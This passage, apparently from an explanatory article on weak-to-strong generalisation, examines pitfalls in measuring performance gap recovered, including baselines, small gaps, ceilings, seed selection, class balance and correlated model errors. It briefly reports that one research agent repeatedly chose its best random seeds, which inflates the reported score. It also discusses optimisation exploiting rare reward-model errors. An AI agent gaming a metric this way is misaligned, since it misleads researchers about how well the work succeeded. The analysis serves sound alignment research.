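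When the untrained student is already far ahead of its teacher, $u$ is close to 1 and PGR stays high even if the student learns almost nothing. Switching from random selection to the learned filter raises recovery from 0.12 to 0.96, but PGR only from 0.83 to 0.99. PGR can even be well above zero when training makes the student worse. If training had lowered the OLMo2 student's score from 73.8% to 60%, its PGR would still be 0.44. When the untrained student is worse than its teacher, as in the last two rows, $u$ is negative and recovery is higher than PGR.

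A study should therefore report the student's zero-shot score, so that readers can work out both fractions. The prompt has to be reasonable, though. In the chess row above, the untrained student scores zero, so recovery also includes what the student gained by learning the answer format from the weak labels.

Another useful baseline is the strong model trained on whatever correct labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides that model's excess error by the weakly supervised student's excess error. A ratio below 1 means training the strong model directly on those few labels would have been better. Most weak-to-strong experiments have such labels, because researchers use them to finetune the teacher.

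Even the teacher's score is defined differently across studies. Burns and colleagues finetuned the teacher on correct labels before measuring it, while Shi and colleagues used the small chat model's score as the starting point. With several teachers, the starting point could be the score of their combined labels or that of the best single teacher. Li and Cai show that a student can beat one of these without beating the other, and that beating either doesn't mean the student matches one trained on correct labels.

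### Small gaps make the ratio unstable

PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling, so it becomes meaningless as the gap approaches zero. EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because all the models had an AUROC above 0.999, and it cut some extremely low PGRs off a graph of its probe results. A small gap also caused the PGR of 15.4 for one student trained on preference data.

Let $G$ be the gap, and let $s_S$, $s_T$ and $s_C$ be the standard errors of the student's, teacher's and ceiling model's scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of PGR is roughly

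$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{s_S^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\, s_T^2 + \text{PGR}^2\, s_C^2}$$

On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of about 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. A PGR of 0.5 then has a standard error of about 0.08 if the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 20 points, and 0.8 if it is 2 points. The true errors are usually somewhat lower because all three models are tested on the same questions, so some of the sampling error cancels out. But these estimates leave out variation between training runs, which would raise them.

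A small gap on one dataset can also distort the average PGR. Suppose a student has PGRs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on four datasets. On a fifth, the gap is half a point and the student ends up 3 points below its teacher, for a PGR of −6. The mean is −0.8, while the median is still 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported medians for their language tasks. Averaging the scores before computing a single PGR, as in the last row of the table above, also reduces the distortion.

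### The ceiling can move

A higher ceiling can lower the recovered fraction even when the student gains more. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and taught two better networks. One reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student gained more than the first (7.6 points compared with 4.1), but its PGR was lower (0.42 compared with 0.58).

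Conversely, anything that weakens the ceiling model makes the student look better. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the ceiling model on the same number of examples as the other models. This is fair for comparing filters, but the ceiling may be lower than if they had used all the available correct labels. In chess, the last student in a chain of models trained with the learned filter solved 48.2% of the puzzles, while the ceiling model solved 40.0%, so recovery was about 1.2.

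Recovered fractions also depend on the quality of the "correct" labels. The chess dataset marks some good moves as wrong, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that about two thirds of the "wrong" moves that the learned filter kept led to a winning mate. Training on the official moves discourages such alternatives. The test also marks some good moves as wrong, so a recovery above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the student plays better chess than the ceiling model.

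*Great Models Think Alike* argues that the usual ceiling is too low for another reason: the teacher correctly answers some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. Counting every question that either model answers correctly raises the average ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2% and lowers PGR from 0.46 to 0.33. But this new ceiling is probably out of reach. When the two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is always right, and a student would have to choose that model's answer every time to reach 89.2%.

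### Choices made with correct labels

In the 2023 study, using correct labels to decide when to stop training would have raised the PGR of direct training by 0.05 to 0.15. Many proposed methods improve on their baselines by no more than that, so a comparison is only fair if both methods use the same stopping rule. EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop, as a real supervisor would have to. It also found that results varied so much between datasets that a supervisor would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels to check that a model had generalised as intended.

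Tuning raises the same problem, but less seriously if it is done on other tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and only eight of the 22 language datasets. A future supervisor could plausibly do something similar, using easier tasks with known answers.

Choosing among random seeds is harder to defend. If accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and the gap between the weak and ceiling models is 2 points, PGR has a standard deviation of 0.25. Reporting the best of five runs then adds about 0.29 to PGR on average. One of Wen and colleagues' agents repeatedly selected seeds this way. Averaging the predictions of many seeds is legitimate, but the ceiling model and the baselines should then be averaged in the same way.

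### Balanced tests and rare events

Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their language datasets. Real data are often much less balanced, and the same models can have a very different PGR on unbalanced data.

In a hypothetical example, three monitors look for malicious computer commands. The teacher correctly classifies 80% of the commands in each class, the student 90% and the ceiling model 95%. On a test with equal numbers of malicious and safe commands, PGR is 10/15, or 0.67. If only 1% of the commands are malicious, accuracy is much less useful, because a monitor that calls everything safe scores 99%. Precision, the share of flagged commands that are malicious, is a more useful measure. It is 3.9% for the teacher, 8.3% for the student and 16.1% for the ceiling model, so the same models have a PGR of only 0.36.

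### Accuracy and optimisation

RLHF trains another model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues skipped this step and assumed the goal was an accurate reward model.

Optimisation can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a reward model judges replies well, except that one reply in 1,000 is bad but gets an absurdly high score. This would hardly affect the model's accuracy on a test. But if someone generates 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that they keep one of these bad replies. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring replies, so two reward models with the same PGR could lead to very different assistants.

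Burns and colleagues list the student's robustness as an open problem. In the best case, they write, the student would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. If not, people could still question it manually, which would put much less optimisation pressure on its errors. A high PGR is better evidence for using the student this way than for using it as a reward model.

### Do model teachers resemble human ones?

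These problems all affect how well a study measures weak-to-strong generalisation between two models. Whether the result would carry over to human supervisors is a separate question. Burns and colleagues name two differences between these experiments and human supervision that could make today's results too optimistic.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls the first difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training data comes from people. They could easily learn to give the answer their human supervisor would give. Pretraining didn't explicitly teach today's students to imitate small language models, and larger students copy their teachers' errors less.

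This difference inflates the results of direct training the most, because direct training relies on the errors being hard to learn. It also inflates the results of confidence filtering, which would keep errors that people make confidently. The confidence loss offers some protection, but only if the student hasn't learned the errors before its own answers begin to count. This method recovered little of the gap when the prompt stated the teacher's answer. Critic training could also do worse, since a model that predicts people well can probably predict which false critiques they would believe. Unsupervised elicitation has no supervisor to imitate, but it might still settle on what people generally believe.

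The second difference is *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the tests, along with human answers. A future model may learn superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning or from unlabelled data, without human demonstrations, and such abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates results for prompting more than for finetuning. It probably does the same for unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the model's prompted answers, and to a lesser extent for the confidence loss.

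The image experiment partly tested this. The students had learned from unlabelled images, so they had never seen the task and nobody could have prompted them to do it. They still clearly outperformed AlexNet, with PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore doesn't require the model to have seen the task before, at least for image classification.

Weak-to-strong generalisation does seem to require some pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, build on earlier proofs that learning can fail from a random start. They prove that a student can beat its teacher if pretraining has already placed the student's parameters near a good solution. The student then improves at first and levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias. The proof doesn't show how much leakage inflates current results, because pretraining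 might bring a model near a good solution with or without examples of the task.

### How similar are different models' errors?

If a student tends to make the same mistakes as its teacher, it has less to correct the teacher with. *Great Models Think Alike* measures this with a score called CAPA. For plain yes-or-no answers it reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

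where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong options.

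By this measure, a student's similarity to its teacher had a correlation of −0.85 with its gain from training, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. They also sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend on two public leaderboards. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although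 at least one model was right on 98.4%. (The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.)

Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the tests. When a model gets nearly everything right, a larger share of its remaining "errors" will be on questions with a wrong answer key or a very tempting wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident in some of the same wrong answers. That comparison covered only 46 questions.

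If the trend is real, it would weaken methods that treat agreement between models as evidence, such as averaging several teachers or keeping the labels that a probe of the student confirms. It would also matter for critic training, where the teacher judges what the student writes. *Great Models Think Alike* tested nine judge models and found that all favoured answers from models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

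None of these studies compares language models with human supervisors. The teacher and student models often come from the same family and learned from similar data, so they may share more errors than a model and a person would. If so, current experiments would underestimate what human labels can do. But models also learn from human text, and *Great Models Think Alike* cites early evidence that image classifiers trained on more data make more human-like mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having people with limited knowledge, such as third-grade pupils, supervise the strongest available models.

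### Reading a reported PGR

1. Check what the zero point is. If it is the teacher's score, find the untrained student's score and compute its PGR as well.
2. Look at the gap in points. Below about 5 points, compare raw scores and ignore the ratio unless the test is very large.
3. Find out how many correct labels the ceiling model trained on, and how reliable they were. A value above 1 usually points to a problem here or to noise.
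4. Look for any use of correct labels in tuning, stopping or choosing between runs, and check whether the baselines had the same help.
5. Look for the number of seeds, and whether the paper reports their average or the best one.
6. Compare the test's class balance and measure of success with the intended use, especially if another model will train against the student's scores.
7. Ask how easily the student could have learned the teacher's errors, and whether it had probably seen similar questions in pretraining.
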